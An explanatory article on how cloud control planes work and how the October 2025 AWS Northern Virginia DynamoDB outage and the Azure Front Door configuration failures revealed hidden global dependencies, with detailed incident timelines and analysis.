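# Large cloud outages as evidence of hidden dependence on global control planes

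## What is a cloud control plane, and why are some of them global?

A cloud control plane is the set of systems and interfaces that create, configure and delete the resources a customer rents from a cloud provider, and control access to them. Providers own large data centres and rent out the servers, storage and software inside them. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Customers send instructions over the internet, and the control plane carries them out.

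Providers market their clouds as collections of separate regions, so a failure in one region should not affect the others. Some control planes, however, serve many regions from one place or from one shared set of data. In October 2025, failures at AWS and Azure disrupted customers far from the original faults and exposed some of these shared dependencies.

A company might rent one server in AWS's Ireland region and store one file in the same region. The file sits in a bucket, a named container in AWS's storage service, S3.

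### Regions, zones and partitions

A region is a provider's group of data centres in one area, which should fail independently of the provider's other regions. Each region contains availability zones, which are made up of one or more data centres with their own power and networking. According to AWS's white paper on fault isolation (2024), the zones in a region are up to 100 kilometres apart, which is far enough that one flood or fire should not hit two of them but near enough to keep copies of data in sync within milliseconds. Every AWS region has at least three zones. The company's server runs in a single zone, so it goes down if that zone fails. The file is less exposed because S3 spreads stored data across several zones. Neither the server nor the file exists in any other region unless the company copies it there.

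Google Cloud uses the words region and zone in much the same way, although in four of its regions, including Stockholm and Osaka, the three zones are still housed in one or two data centres.

When AWS added Ireland as its second region, after Northern Virginia, its engineers considered a seamless global network instead of isolated regions. S3 would have been a single store, with every file readable and changeable from either side of the Atlantic. They dropped the idea because errors could have spread from one region to the other, according to *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS*, a retrospective on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer. AWS's global services are exceptions to that decision.

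AWS also groups its regions into partitions, each with its own identity system, so credentials from one partition do not work in another. The four current partitions are the ordinary commercial regions, China, GovCloud for US government work, and the European Sovereign Cloud. Ireland and Northern Virginia are both in the commercial partition, so they share an identity system.

### The two planes

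The terms control plane and data plane come from network routers. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules, and its control plane makes and distributes those rules. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* applies the same division to cloud services, in which the data plane does a service's everyday work.

The control plane performs a long series of tasks to launch the company's server, and *Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, lists several of them. The control plane finds a physical machine with room, allocates a network connection, prepares a disk, generates credentials and installs firewall rules. It then records the results in several databases and sends the configuration to the machine. After that, the data plane routes the server's traffic and reads and writes its disk. Similarly, creating the bucket for the file is a control plane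 operation, while putting the file in and reading it back are data plane operations.

Microsoft makes the same distinction between the control plane and the data plane. *Azure control plane and data plane* explains that all management requests for the worldwide Azure cloud go to one web address, while a customer's stored files have their own address, which keeps working when the management address does not. Controls on one plane do not always apply to the other. For example, Microsoft warns that a lock that stops users from deleting a database does not stop them from deleting its data with queries.

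Amazon's engineers found over the years that control planes fail more often than data planes because they are more complex. Data planes are much busier, often by orders of magnitude. Most customers also care more about keeping an existing server running than about being able to launch another immediately. These are all reasons to keep the two planes separate.

### How a server outlives the system that launched it

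Static stability is AWS's name for a design in which running systems keep working, without any change, while something they depend on is down. The company's server has this property because the physical machine under it holds a local copy of everything it needs to route the server's traffic. If the control plane for launching servers fails, the machine receives no updates, such as a new firewall rule or the addition of a second server to the network, but existing traffic still flows and the file stays readable. The server can also restart, because a reboot doesn't need a control plane either, according to AWS's *Static stability*.

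Static stability covers only resources that already exist. AWS gives the example of a service that needs six servers to handle its traffic. A customer who spreads nine servers over three zones can lose a whole zone and still have six, but must run 50% more machines than the traffic requires. A customer who runs only six, two to a zone, is left with four and must request two more from the control plane during the failure, when complex systems are more likely to malfunction. So a workload's static stability depends partly on the provider's engineering and partly on what the customer paid for in advance. This is AWS's own account of its design, and much of the outside evidence on whether it is accurate comes from outages.

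### Why providers centralise, and what it costs

Most AWS services have a separate control plane in every region. A global service has one control plane that serves many regions. AWS usually keeps it in a single region, most often Northern Virginia, while the data plane runs around the world.

Permissions are a strong reason for regions to share one set of records. A company has one account, and its employees expect the same rights wherever they work. If every region kept separate records, an administrator removing a dismissed employee's access would have to do so in each region, and could miss one.

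Google faced the problem on a much larger scale with Zanzibar, which stores permissions for Google Cloud, Drive, YouTube and many other services. Pang, Cáceres and colleagues explain in *Zanzibar* (2019) that they could not divide its more than two trillion access lists by geography, because a request for any object can come from anywhere, so they copied all of the lists to tens of data centres. They also needed to track the true order of changes worldwide. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers, and Charlie then adds new text. A data centre that checks Bob's request against the old list will show him text he should not see. Zanzibar therefore gives each change a timestamp that reflects this order, and a service can require a check to use records at least as fresh as the document. Most checks can then use local copies. Always checking the latest records would have required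 slow communication between distant data centres and lowered availability.

Keeping names unique also requires a common register. By default, no two buckets in a partition can have the same name, so creating the company's bucket in Ireland involves a check in Northern Virginia. If the company later deletes the bucket, another customer can take the name and, as AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets* warns, may receive requests meant for the old bucket. AWS now also offers names that only one account can ever use, and recommends them as a security practice.

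Billing and quotas can require regions to share a count of usage. To issue a single bill, the provider must gather usage from every region into one set of accounts. A quota limits how much of a service a customer may use. Google Cloud sets quotas, generally for each project (its unit for grouping resources), to keep customers from overloading its services, and it blocks most requests that exceed them. When a quota covers several regions, those regions need a common count or at least common rules.

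Providers build worldwide edge networks for speed. They run hundreds of small locations close to users, which pass on traffic, keep copies of popular content and answer queries to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that turns website names into network addresses. AWS reports more than 400 of these locations. A customer sets up a website's delivery once, and the provider distributes the settings to every location.

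Google advertises its "global cloud management plane" as a convenience for customers who work in several regions. Google keeps permission policies and worldwide firewall rules in replicated databases, whereas AWS tends to host each global control plane in one home region. Losing a single region should therefore matter less in Google's design, but a mistaken entry in the shared data can spread to every replica.

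When a global control plane has a single home region, a failure there can block changes everywhere else. AWS accepts this risk for Route 53, its DNS service. According to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon Route 53 DNS*, the control plane is more centralised than the data plane and puts durable, consistent records ahead of high availability. AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* (2025) introduced an option that aims to restore the ability to change public DNS records within 60 minutes if Northern Virginia becomes unavailable. Even with this option, a customer could be unable for up to an hour to redirect visitors by editing those records. Google has reduced the problem differently, by providing regional read-only addresses for information about some global resources. According to Google Cloud, a program that uses these addresses avoids potential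 faults in the global control plane.

Copying also takes time, so a permission change made in one place may not appear immediately in another. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to keep such changes out of any part of an application that must stay available.

### Written in Virginia, checked in Ireland

AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), the service that checks every request to AWS against the customer's permissions, is a good example of a global control plane with local data planes. Suppose an administrator at the company writes a rule that lets its server read the file. The rule goes to IAM's control plane in Northern Virginia, the only one for all the commercial regions, even if the administrator, the server and the file are all in Ireland. IAM then copies the rule to every region the company has enabled. Each region has an independent IAM data plane, which AWS describes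 as essentially a read-only replica of the central records, spread over at least three zones. When the server requests the file, IAM checks the request against the replica in Ireland, so no message has to cross the Atlantic.

This is static stability applied to permissions. If the connection to Northern Virginia breaks, permission checks in Ireland continue to use the last rules received. Long-term access keys work indefinitely, and the company can request new temporary credentials from the regional address for at least 24 hours. But it may be unable to add, change or remove users and permissions, or to use some ways of signing in to the management website. In regions that customers must switch on themselves, the older global address for temporary credentials still leads to Northern Virginia. AWS advises customers to use the regional address instead.

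In December 2023, AWS permission changes stopped reaching 16 regions, including Ireland, according to AWS status messages preserved in the outage tracker IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). Checks against existing permissions continued as before, but work that needed new permissions, such as setting up a new cluster in one of AWS's managed services, had problems. AWS eventually delivered every delayed change.

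Employees sign in through a related service, IAM Identity Center, whose home region the customer chooses. Since February 2026, AWS has let customers replicate the service to additional regions so that employees can still reach their accounts if the home region has problems (AWS, 2026).

A replica that receives no updates also keeps permissions that should be removed. If the company discovers an intruder during such a failure, it may be unable to withdraw the intruder's rights through IAM until the connection returns. Checking permissions locally also doesn't protect Ireland from mistaken or malicious changes made in the control plane in Northern Virginia, because the replica would receive them as valid rules.

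### From one server to a dedicated cluster

AI developers rent from the same providers on a far larger scale. A dedicated cluster is a large group of AI servers that a cloud provider runs but reserves for one customer. AWS built Project Rainier, one of the largest AI clusters, with Anthropic, and Amazon said it contained nearly half a million of its Trainium2 chips. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million of those chips to train its Claude models and run them for customers. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The research organisation RAND points out that someone who stole the weights would gain direct access to the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power.

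Reserving hardware determines who may use the chips, but not whose systems manage them. Even zones in different states can share management systems. Google offers a zone for AI work in Lincoln, Nebraska, whose parent zone belongs to a region in Council Bluffs, Iowa. According to Google Cloud's *AI Zones*, the two zones share software update schedules and sometimes infrastructure. An outage can show whether a cluster stops when a shared service fails. It takes separate evidence to show whether someone in control of that service could read or change what the cluster holds, including model weights.

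## What failed in Northern Virginia in October 2025, and what failed outside it?

On the night of 19 October 2025, a software fault left DynamoDB, AWS's main database service, without a working network address in Northern Virginia. Many other AWS services keep records in DynamoDB, so the failure spread to the systems that launch servers and connect them to the network. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates the event from 11:48 PM to 2:20 PM the next day, or 14 hours and 32 minutes. Most of the failures were confined to the region, but a few affected customers elsewhere. Those for which AWS gives times ended within the first three hours.

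The times below are in Pacific Daylight Time, which AWS uses. The outage began on a Monday, at 2:48 AM local time in Virginia and 7:48 AM in Ireland.

### How the address became empty

A program that uses DynamoDB first looks up the service's name in DNS and receives the numerical address of a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and AWS often changes the share of traffic that each one receives. Two software components, the Planner and the Enactor, make these changes. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists load balancers and their shares. The Enactor carries out the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. AWS runs three Enactors in three availability zones, all doing the same job, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

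*AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatic transcript published by Kazuya, records a conference talk in which Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explained the mechanism in more detail than the post-incident report does. For each new plan, an Enactor builds a complete new set of DNS records and then moves one pointer from the old set to the new one. Customers' lookups follow the pointer. An Enactor must take a lock before changing an address, so that two Enactors can't change the same address at once. Other AWS teams store such locks in DynamoDB, but the DynamoDB team put theirs in Route 53 because they might need the Enactors to repair DynamoDB itself. DynamoDB has several addresses in each region, such as those for different versions of the internet protocol, and each address has its own lock.

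An Enactor checks only once, before it starts on the list of addresses, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. One check is usually enough because the work is quick. On 19 October, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, paused after each failure, and fell far behind the others. Howard said the team had expected such failures to be spread evenly across the three Enactors.

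The race then went roughly as follows. The plan numbers are invented.

1. The Planner writes plan 100. Enactor A checks that it is newer than plan 99, the live one, and starts work.
2. Enactor A gets stuck waiting for locks. Meanwhile the Planner writes plans 101 to 130.
3. Enactor B takes plan 130 and quickly applies it to every address, including DynamoDB's main address for the region.
4. Enactor B finishes and starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 130.
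5. Enactor A finally gets the lock for the main address. Its check is long out of date, but it does not repeat it, and it replaces plan 130 with plan 100.
6. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is thirty plans old. Plan 100 is now the live plan, so the main address leads nowhere.
7. Later updates fail as well, and the address stays empty until engineers repair it by hand.

Step 7 made the outage much worse. According to Howard, the Enactors would otherwise have installed a newer plan and ended the problem very quickly. But whenever an Enactor changes the live plan, it also saves a pointer to the previous one so that an operator can restore it. Route 53 makes both changes or neither. The previous plan no longer existed, so the code could not save the pointer, and the whole update failed.

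Surfing Complexity (2025), a blog on software failures, points out that every mechanism involved was there to improve reliability: the spare Enactors, the locks, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the saved pointer. Each was a sensible precaution against a particular failure, but AWS's engineers had not foreseen how the mechanisms would behave together when one Enactor ran very late.

### Models of the race

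Outside programmers soon reproduced the race from AWS's description. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, built a simplified system with one Planner and two Enactors. A model checker searches the possible orders of events for one that breaks a stated rule. Younas's rule was that DNS must stay valid even when an older plan has replaced a newer one. The checker stored 23,201 distinct states and found a violation in which the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, the slower one replaces plan 4 with plan 3, and the clean-up then deletes plan 3. Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps a single action that nothing can interrupt.

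*TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) translates this model into TLA+, a language for describing systems mathematically. The first version treated all of an Enactor's work as one uninterrupted action, so the race could not occur. The race appeared once the author split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, because another Enactor can act between these steps. According to the post, the split is a way to gain speed, although Howard said his team cared little about how much work the Enactors completed, as long as one of them made progress.

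Both models are based on AWS's own report, so they show that its explanation is coherent but can't confirm that it describes what happened that night. AWS's engineers, who had the logs and the source code, later built their own TLA+ model to test the repair. They found that the original design did not contain the race condition, which small code changes had introduced over the years. As Surfing Complexity notes, a formal model made at the design stage would therefore have missed the fault.

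### Fifty minutes to find it, another hour and three quarters to fix it

By 12:38 AM, 50 minutes into the outage, AWS's engineers had traced it to DynamoDB's DNS records. (Amazon's statement that day gave the time as 12:26 AM.) Hundreds of alarms had gone off for Howard's team alone. One pointed directly to the cause, but the engineers needed 15 minutes to find it. The real plans also had long random identifiers instead of numbers, which made them hard to tell apart in the middle of the night.

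Many of the team's repair tools relied on the Enactors, which were broken. By 1:15 AM, engineers had made temporary repairs that let some internal AWS services reach DynamoDB again and got important tools working. They restored all the DNS records at 2:25 AM, but some customers had to wait until 2:40 AM because DNS systems temporarily store recent answers, including empty ones.

### Why new servers failed for hours afterwards

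According to AWS, servers that were already running in Northern Virginia stayed healthy throughout the event. This is the outcome AWS aims for with its principle of static stability. But starting a new server remained difficult long after DynamoDB had recovered.

AWS's server rental service, EC2, manages the physical machines in its data centres through leases. To keep each machine's lease, a management program must complete a check with the machine every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they began to fail at 11:48 PM, and leases across the region ran out over the next two and a half hours. EC2 does not place new servers on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, customers who tried to launch servers received errors about insufficient capacity, even though the machines were still there.

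The management programs then tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The renewals took so long that they timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The system was fully occupied but made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM, after trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management programs, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 AM every machine had a lease again.

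A new server also needs network settings before it can communicate, and a backlog of these had built up. The system that distributes the settings was delayed from 6:21 AM to 10:36 AM, so customers could launch servers but not always connect to them. AWS removed the last of its limits on launch requests at 1:50 PM.

The late settings also caused a failure in Network Load Balancer, which many customers use to spread traffic over their own servers. The service regularly tests its equipment and removes any that seems unhealthy. During the outage it tested new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, so healthy equipment failed the test, went out of service, passed the next test and came back. These constant changes overloaded the testing system and slowed its tests, which triggered an automatic response that moved traffic away from whole availability zones, taking working capacity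 out of use. Engineers ended the connection errors by switching off this response at 9:36 AM, and turned it back on at 2:09 PM.

In two AWS services, servers survived the original fault, but the software managing them had been written on the assumption that new ones would always be available. Some clusters in Redshift, which analyses large data sets, were running when the outage began but became unusable during it. When their credentials expired, Redshift's automation tried to replace the underlying servers, but the replacements could not launch. AWS restored the last of these clusters at 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began and well after its official end. Failed health checks also led automation to shut down servers that supported Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, and AWS could not quickly replace them.

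The leases also complicate AWS's general claim that a server can reboot without the control plane. According to the post-incident report, a machine whose lease had run out needed a new one before EC2 could process further state changes for the servers on it. The report lists shutdowns and reboots among the actions the lease system tracks, but AWS does not mention any server that failed to restart for this reason.

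### What reached other regions

The launch failures and load-balancer errors were limited to Northern Virginia. The company from the earlier example, with one server and one file in Ireland, would have had no reason to notice them, but it could have had trouble signing in.

From 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM, some customers got errors when they tried to sign in to the AWS Management Console, the website for managing AWS resources, in regions outside Northern Virginia. The errors affected people who signed in with an account's root credential, which has the widest powers over the account, or through their employer's identity system using AWS's general sign-in address. Customers who had set up IAM Identity Center in Northern Virginia could not sign in with it either. In Ireland, this lasted from 7:51 to 9:25 in the morning, and an administrator there might have been locked out of the console while the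 company's server kept working normally.

The problem with Redshift went further because it stopped everyday work. For about an hour and a half, customers in every AWS region could not run Redshift queries if they used credentials from IAM, AWS's permissions service. Redshift looked up users' groups through an IAM interface in Northern Virginia, wherever the cluster was, which AWS describes as a defect in Redshift. Customers who signed in with user accounts held in the cluster itself were unaffected. A healthy cluster in Ireland could thus fail to run a query because the lookup went to Northern Virginia instead of IAM's local copy in Ireland.

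Customers also could not open, read or update support cases from 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM. The Support Center moved to another region as planned, but it still relied on a separate system for information about customers' accounts. AWS had designed the Support Center to bypass that system if a request to it failed. In this outage the requests succeeded but returned wrong information, so the Support Center did not use the bypass and turned away legitimate customers. AWS took further steps at 2:58 AM to prevent a repeat.

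DynamoDB mostly kept working in other regions. Customers using its global tables, which keep copies of the same data in several regions, could still read and change the copies outside Northern Virginia, but updates to and from Northern Virginia arrived late until 2:32 AM.

| Effect outside Northern Virginia | Time (PDT) | Duration | Share of the 14 h 32 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console sign-in errors | 11:51 PM–1:25 AM | 1 h 34 min | 11% |
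| Redshift queries with IAM credentials | 11:47 PM–1:20 AM | 1 h 33 min | 11% |
| Delayed copying of global tables | 11:48 PM–2:32 AM | 2 h 44 min | 19% |
| No access to support cases | 11:48 PM–2:40 AM | 2 h 52 min | 20% |

The last of these effects ended 11 hours and 40 minutes before the event as a whole. Sign-in and Redshift queries recovered within ten minutes of 1:15 AM, by which time engineers had reconnected some internal services to DynamoDB. Customers regained access to the database about an hour later. The timing suggests the two failures were short because AWS found a quick workaround. Nothing in AWS's account indicates that they would have ended by themselves if the repair had taken all day.

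The list may not be complete. During the outage, AWS warned in its public status notice that global services relying on Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1), such as changes to IAM, might also have problems, Sayer reported for Network World. A customer in Ireland might therefore have been unable to change permissions for a time. The post-incident report says IAM was impaired but does not give separate times for permission changes.

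AWS also reports that the outage affected what it calls lifecycle operations in the Northern Virginia region for Outposts, the racks of AWS equipment that customers install in their own buildings. Some management tasks for this equipment therefore depended on systems that had failed. AWS gives no details or times, and it does not report that programs already running on Outposts stopped.

Popular services such as Slack and Snapchat also had problems, but this is weaker evidence of a shared control plane. When Northern Virginia fails, an app hosted there fails for users in London as well as New York because of where it runs. *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet-monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains that even applications spread over several regions could fail if they needed data, coordination or some other service from Northern Virginia. Some of those dependencies are part of AWS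 and others come from the customer's own design, and a list of the apps that went down does not distinguish between them.

### Switching off the automation everywhere

The race could have happened in any AWS region, because each region had its own Planner and Enactors but ran the same software in the same arrangement. This is a common software fault, the same defect in systems that are otherwise separate. Unlike the sign-in problem, it did not require other regions to depend on anything in Northern Virginia.

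AWS therefore turned off DynamoDB's DNS automation worldwide. According to Kazuya's transcript, it finished at 5:38 AM, almost six hours after the outage began, when the engineers knew a race condition existed but did not yet fully understand it. The existing DNS records stayed in place, and customers in other regions could keep using DynamoDB. Without the automation, AWS could not easily add capacity, but Howard said the service plans its capacity weeks or months ahead and does not need to add any in an emergency. The team had a tested fix by 22 October, installed it in one region by 24 October, and had it in every region, with the automation running again, by 28 October.

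In its post-incident report, the company also promised to add safeguards against incorrect DNS plans, limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and slow incoming work when queues for network settings grow too long. It is building tests of how the lease system recovers. These measures deal mainly with the failures inside Northern Virginia. The company named no specific repair for sign-in or the Redshift lookup, and committed only to look for further ways to avoid such effects.

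Howard also described a longer project to divide DynamoDB into cells, which are separate copies of the service within one region, each with its own DNS name and DNS management. A mistake like the one in October should then affect a single cell instead of the whole region. AWS had already divided parts of DynamoDB this way, but not its DNS management. The change requires customers to update the software they use to connect.

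In November AWS introduced its recovery option for Route 53. If Northern Virginia fails, the option moves control of public DNS records to Oregon, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon Route 53 Accelerated Recovery for managing public DNS records*. Customers have to switch the option on in advance. But before the move is complete, Route 53 may accept a change and report success even though the change is stuck in Northern Virginia. The change is lost unless the customer notices and submits it again.

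That announcement mentions an earlier, undated disruption in Northern Virginia during which customers could not change their DNS records. It has not been established that the October outage had this effect. Howard said that Route 53 behaved normally throughout the October event, and AWS's engineers repaired DynamoDB by changing its Route 53 records.

### Measurements and estimates from outside AWS

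Nearly everything known about the inner workings of the failure comes from AWS, because outsiders could measure only what reached the public internet. ThousandEyes detected lost data at the edge of AWS's network in Virginia at 11:49 PM, a minute after AWS's stated start, and saw service recover between about 2:22 and 2:35 AM. These times agree well with AWS's times for the DynamoDB failure. ThousandEyes's evidence on the network itself is less consistent, since it reported no network problems on the day of the outage and described the lost data only in a later analysis.

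In tests by the insurer Parametrix, described in its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025), three of the region's six availability zones had trouble launching servers for 3 hours and 15 minutes, while the other three had only minor problems. AWS's report leaves out this difference, which meant that a customer's experience depended partly on which zones it used. Parametrix also calls EC2 "largely unavailable" in the first phase of the outage, whereas AWS reports that running servers were unharmed. Both could be true if Parametrix was counting failed requests to EC2's control plane, or applications that had lost their database, but its article does not explain the measurement.

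Estimates of the cost vary widely because they count different things. Parametrix estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, estimated only insurers' losses, at $38 million to $581 million, and thought the true figure was probably near the low end. Parametrix notes that most cyber policies start paying after 8 to 12 hours of disruption, so many affected companies would receive nothing. It also sells insurance that pays out sooner, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this gap in coverage.

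Another widely repeated figure is much less reliable. The design agency Tenscope estimated that Amazon lost about $72.8 million an hour, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leads to estimated losses of $75 million per hour*. Tenscope divided each company's annual revenue by the 8,760 hours in a year, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Massive AWS outage snarls the internet overnight*. For Amazon, that implies annual revenue of about $638 billion. The estimate would be right only if Amazon had earned nothing anywhere during the outage and no customer had come back later to buy the same thing.

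The number of people and organisations affected is also uncertain. CyberCube used a model to estimate that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organisations, including more than 2,000 large ones. Parametrix saw disruption at roughly 30% of the more than 7,000 technology providers it monitors. The internet measurement company Ookla counted more than 17 million user reports worldwide, according to TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025), but one person can report several services, and many people report none. None of these figures separates customers with systems in Northern Virginia from those with systems elsewhere that were disrupted through a shared service.

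## How did configuration changes stop Azure Front Door worldwide?

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives connections to websites and apps at locations around the world and forwards them to the servers behind them. Bad configuration data crashed part of it on 9 October 2025 and disrupted it worldwide on 29 October. The AWS outage affected other regions mainly because systems there sent requests to Northern Virginia. Front Door's locations can handle visitors without contacting a central system, but its control plane sends the same data to all of them, and in October that data made them crash. Microsoft also ran the Azure Portal, its website for managing Azure resources, behind Front Door, so administrators lost their usual way of responding.

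The times below are in UTC.

### What Front Door does

Suppose a shop keeps its website on servers in one Azure region and uses Front Door to deliver it. A visitor in Nairobi connects to one of Front Door's edge sites instead of directly to the region. A server at the edge site checks the request against the shop's firewall rules and forwards it to the shop's server, called the origin. If the shop has origins in several regions, Front Door spreads requests across them, according to Microsoft's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*.

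*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), written by three Microsoft managers after the outages, describes a service with more than 210 edge sites shared by hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft considers it impractical to give each customer its own hardware or virtual machine at every site, so a configuration that crashes a server affects everyone who uses that server. Visitors' encrypted connections also end at these servers, so Front Door is technically able to read traffic as well as interrupt it. Microsoft's accounts of the October failures describe crashes, delays and failed connections, but no exposure of data.

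When the shop changes a setting, Front Door's control plane translates the change into metadata that the edge servers can use. Customers' changes, such as a new firewall rule, used to reach the whole world in 5 to 10 minutes, which is normal for the industry. New versions of Front Door's software take two to three weeks to reach every site, and Microsoft holds daily updates to shared security data for more than 12 hours during rollout. Both October failures came from the faster customer changes.

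Microsoft relied on a protection system called ConfigShield to catch bad changes in those few minutes. ConfigShield sent each change to a small group of servers first and then to larger groups. It waited about a minute at each stage and continued only if the servers stayed healthy. After a successful rollout, it saved a snapshot of customers' settings as the "last known good" configuration, which Front Door could return to if a later change caused problems.

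### 9 October: a clean-up that skipped the checks

The first failure began with a new version of the control plane, which Microsoft had rolled out six weeks earlier. On 7 October, a specific sequence of changes to a customer's profile caused this version to produce faulty metadata, and some edge servers crashed. ConfigShield stopped the metadata before it affected customers. Microsoft then switched off the new control plane and relied on the previous version, which was still running beside it. Microsoft's preliminary review of the incident (tracking ID QNBQ-5W8), copied in Pingoru's *Document Drafter incident* (2025), describes what went wrong next.

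Engineers still had to remove the faulty metadata. They started at 07:30 on 9 October, but ConfigShield was blocking all updates to the affected profiles, including the clean-up, so they temporarily bypassed it. Without its checks, the faulty metadata moved on to later stages and crashed servers that were handling customers' traffic. The effects began at 07:50 and grew for about 90 minutes.

The crashes affected about 26% of Front Door's infrastructure in Europe and Africa. Front Door moved traffic to nearby sites, some of them in Asia and the Middle East, just as the working day was adding to the load. Those sites became overloaded until another layer of protection spread the traffic more widely. The failure rate peaked at about 17% in Africa, compared with 6% in Europe and 2.7% in the Middle East and Asia Pacific.

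At 09:04, engineers recognised the bug they had seen two days earlier. They restarted the servers, some by hand. Availability recovered by 12:50, and speed returned to normal by 16:00, 8 hours and 10 minutes after the first effects.

Microsoft's first public notice appeared on its status page at 10:01, more than two hours into the failure. At 11:01 Microsoft was still telling customers that it had "ruled out any deployments" as the trigger. The clean-up may not have been a deployment in the narrow sense, but customers were unlikely to guess from that statement that an operation by Microsoft's own engineers had started the failure.

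### The portal's detour

An administrator whose website stops responding normally opens the Azure Portal to find the fault, redirect traffic or ask for help. On 9 October, the portal was failing for the same reason as the website. A columnist for Redmond Magazine (2025) who was in London got into the portal on about the fifth try.

At 11:59, more than four hours after the failure began, Microsoft ran scripts that changed the portal's load-balancing settings and routed some of its traffic to bypass Front Door. Front Door became fully available again less than an hour later.

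Routing the portal's traffic around Front Door led to a second failure that evening (tracking ID QKNQ-PB8). Engineers began moving the traffic back to Front Door at 19:39, and four minutes later Microsoft's management portals were failing again. A copy of Microsoft's timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), shows that the Azure Portal was available again at 21:30, but other management portals had problems until 23:59.

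*Azure Front Door as Single Point of Failure* (2025), a blog post by Modern Work Mindset, gives the likely cause. The scripts used an older API version that lacked a required setting, so they deleted that setting. Front Door then classified the portal's servers as unhealthy. This would explain why the fault stayed hidden until the traffic returned.

An earlier Front Door failure had affected the portal on 30 July 2024. According to another copied timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the portal's team noticed trouble two minutes after it began. Network monitoring took another 23 minutes to connect the portal's problems with a fault at one European site.

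### 29 October: a crash that came too late

The second Front Door failure began when customers made a series of changes while two versions of the control plane were in use. The combination produced metadata that the edge servers could not handle. Microsoft initially blamed "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025), which could suggest a customer mistake. Microsoft's final review (tracking ID YKYN-BWZ), copied in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025), describes the changes as valid and not malicious. The defects were in Microsoft's control plane and edge servers, and Microsoft had not tested every feature across different control plane versions.

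This time the bad configuration went through ConfigShield and passed every check, because the servers crashed about five minutes after receiving it. When settings change, an edge server lets requests already in progress continue under the old settings, then frees the memory those settings occupied. To do this safely, the software counts how many of its parts are still using each piece of data. A bug in the counting code crashed the server during this cleanup, after it had already reported success. On 9 October the servers crashed while loading the configuration, so ConfigShield was able to catch that fault at first.

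| Time | The bad configuration | Safety systems |
|---|---|---|
| 15:35 | The control plane produces it | – |
| 15:36 | It reaches pre-production servers | Servers report healthy |
| 15:39 | It is on most edge sites | Servers report healthy |
| 15:41 | The first crashes begin | – |
| 15:43 | Crashes continue to spread | ConfigShield blocks all further changes |
| 15:45 | Sites worldwide are affected | – |
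| 15:48 | – | Monitoring alerts engineers |

ConfigShield reacted within two minutes of the first crash, but the configuration had already spread nearly everywhere. Static stability lets edge servers keep running on a local copy of their settings if the control plane stops. It gives no protection when a working control plane delivers a harmful update, as happened here. Shared data spread a fault across Google Cloud in a similar way in June 2025.

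### Why recovery took all evening

The crash came after ConfigShield had saved the new settings as the last known good configuration, so the planned remedy of restoring that configuration would have brought the fault back. Engineers decided against using older snapshots because they were concerned about the system's stability. At 17:10 they began removing the bad entries from the latest snapshot by hand, and by 17:50 every edge site could get the corrected version.

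Getting the servers to load it took much longer. On each server, a master process loads configurations and manages several worker processes that handle visitors' requests. When the master crashed, its workers stopped too. Each server also keeps a local store of settings it has already translated, which allows a restart in about an hour. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the second post in Microsoft's series on the repairs, explains that a defect in the recovery process made this store unusable. The servers had to fetch and translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again, which took about 4.5 hours.

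Some visitors could not look up a website's address, because Front Door ran its own DNS service on the same edge sites. The DNS servers recovered at 18:30, and engineers then gradually returned traffic to the healthy sites to avoid overloading them. Microsoft declared the failure over at 00:05 on 30 October, after 8 hours and 24 minutes.

Microsoft moved the portal off Front Door at 17:26, an hour and 45 minutes after the failure began, which was faster than on 9 October. Some parts of the portal, such as the Azure Marketplace, had no alternative route and continued to fail. Customers also had trouble opening support cases in the portal and by phone. For customers with Premier and Unified support plans, Microsoft attributed this to technical and staffing problems.

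### How far the failure reached

Microsoft's list of affected services includes Azure SQL Database, Azure Databricks, Microsoft 365, the security products Defender and Sentinel, and parts of Entra ID, its identity service. The Stack reported that Azure's status page marked the incident as critical in every region. Affected customers included Starbucks, Costco and Capital One, according to SiliconANGLE's *Azure outage takes multiple Microsoft services, customer websites offline* (2025), and Microsoft's investor relations page briefly went down just before the company released its earnings.

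A service on the list of affected services may have failed only in part. For example, a database could have kept running while the web page for managing it was unreachable. Virtual machines and Azure Resource Manager, the system that receives management requests, are not on the list, although Microsoft notes that the list is incomplete. Administrators who managed Azure with scripts instead of the portal may therefore have kept some control.

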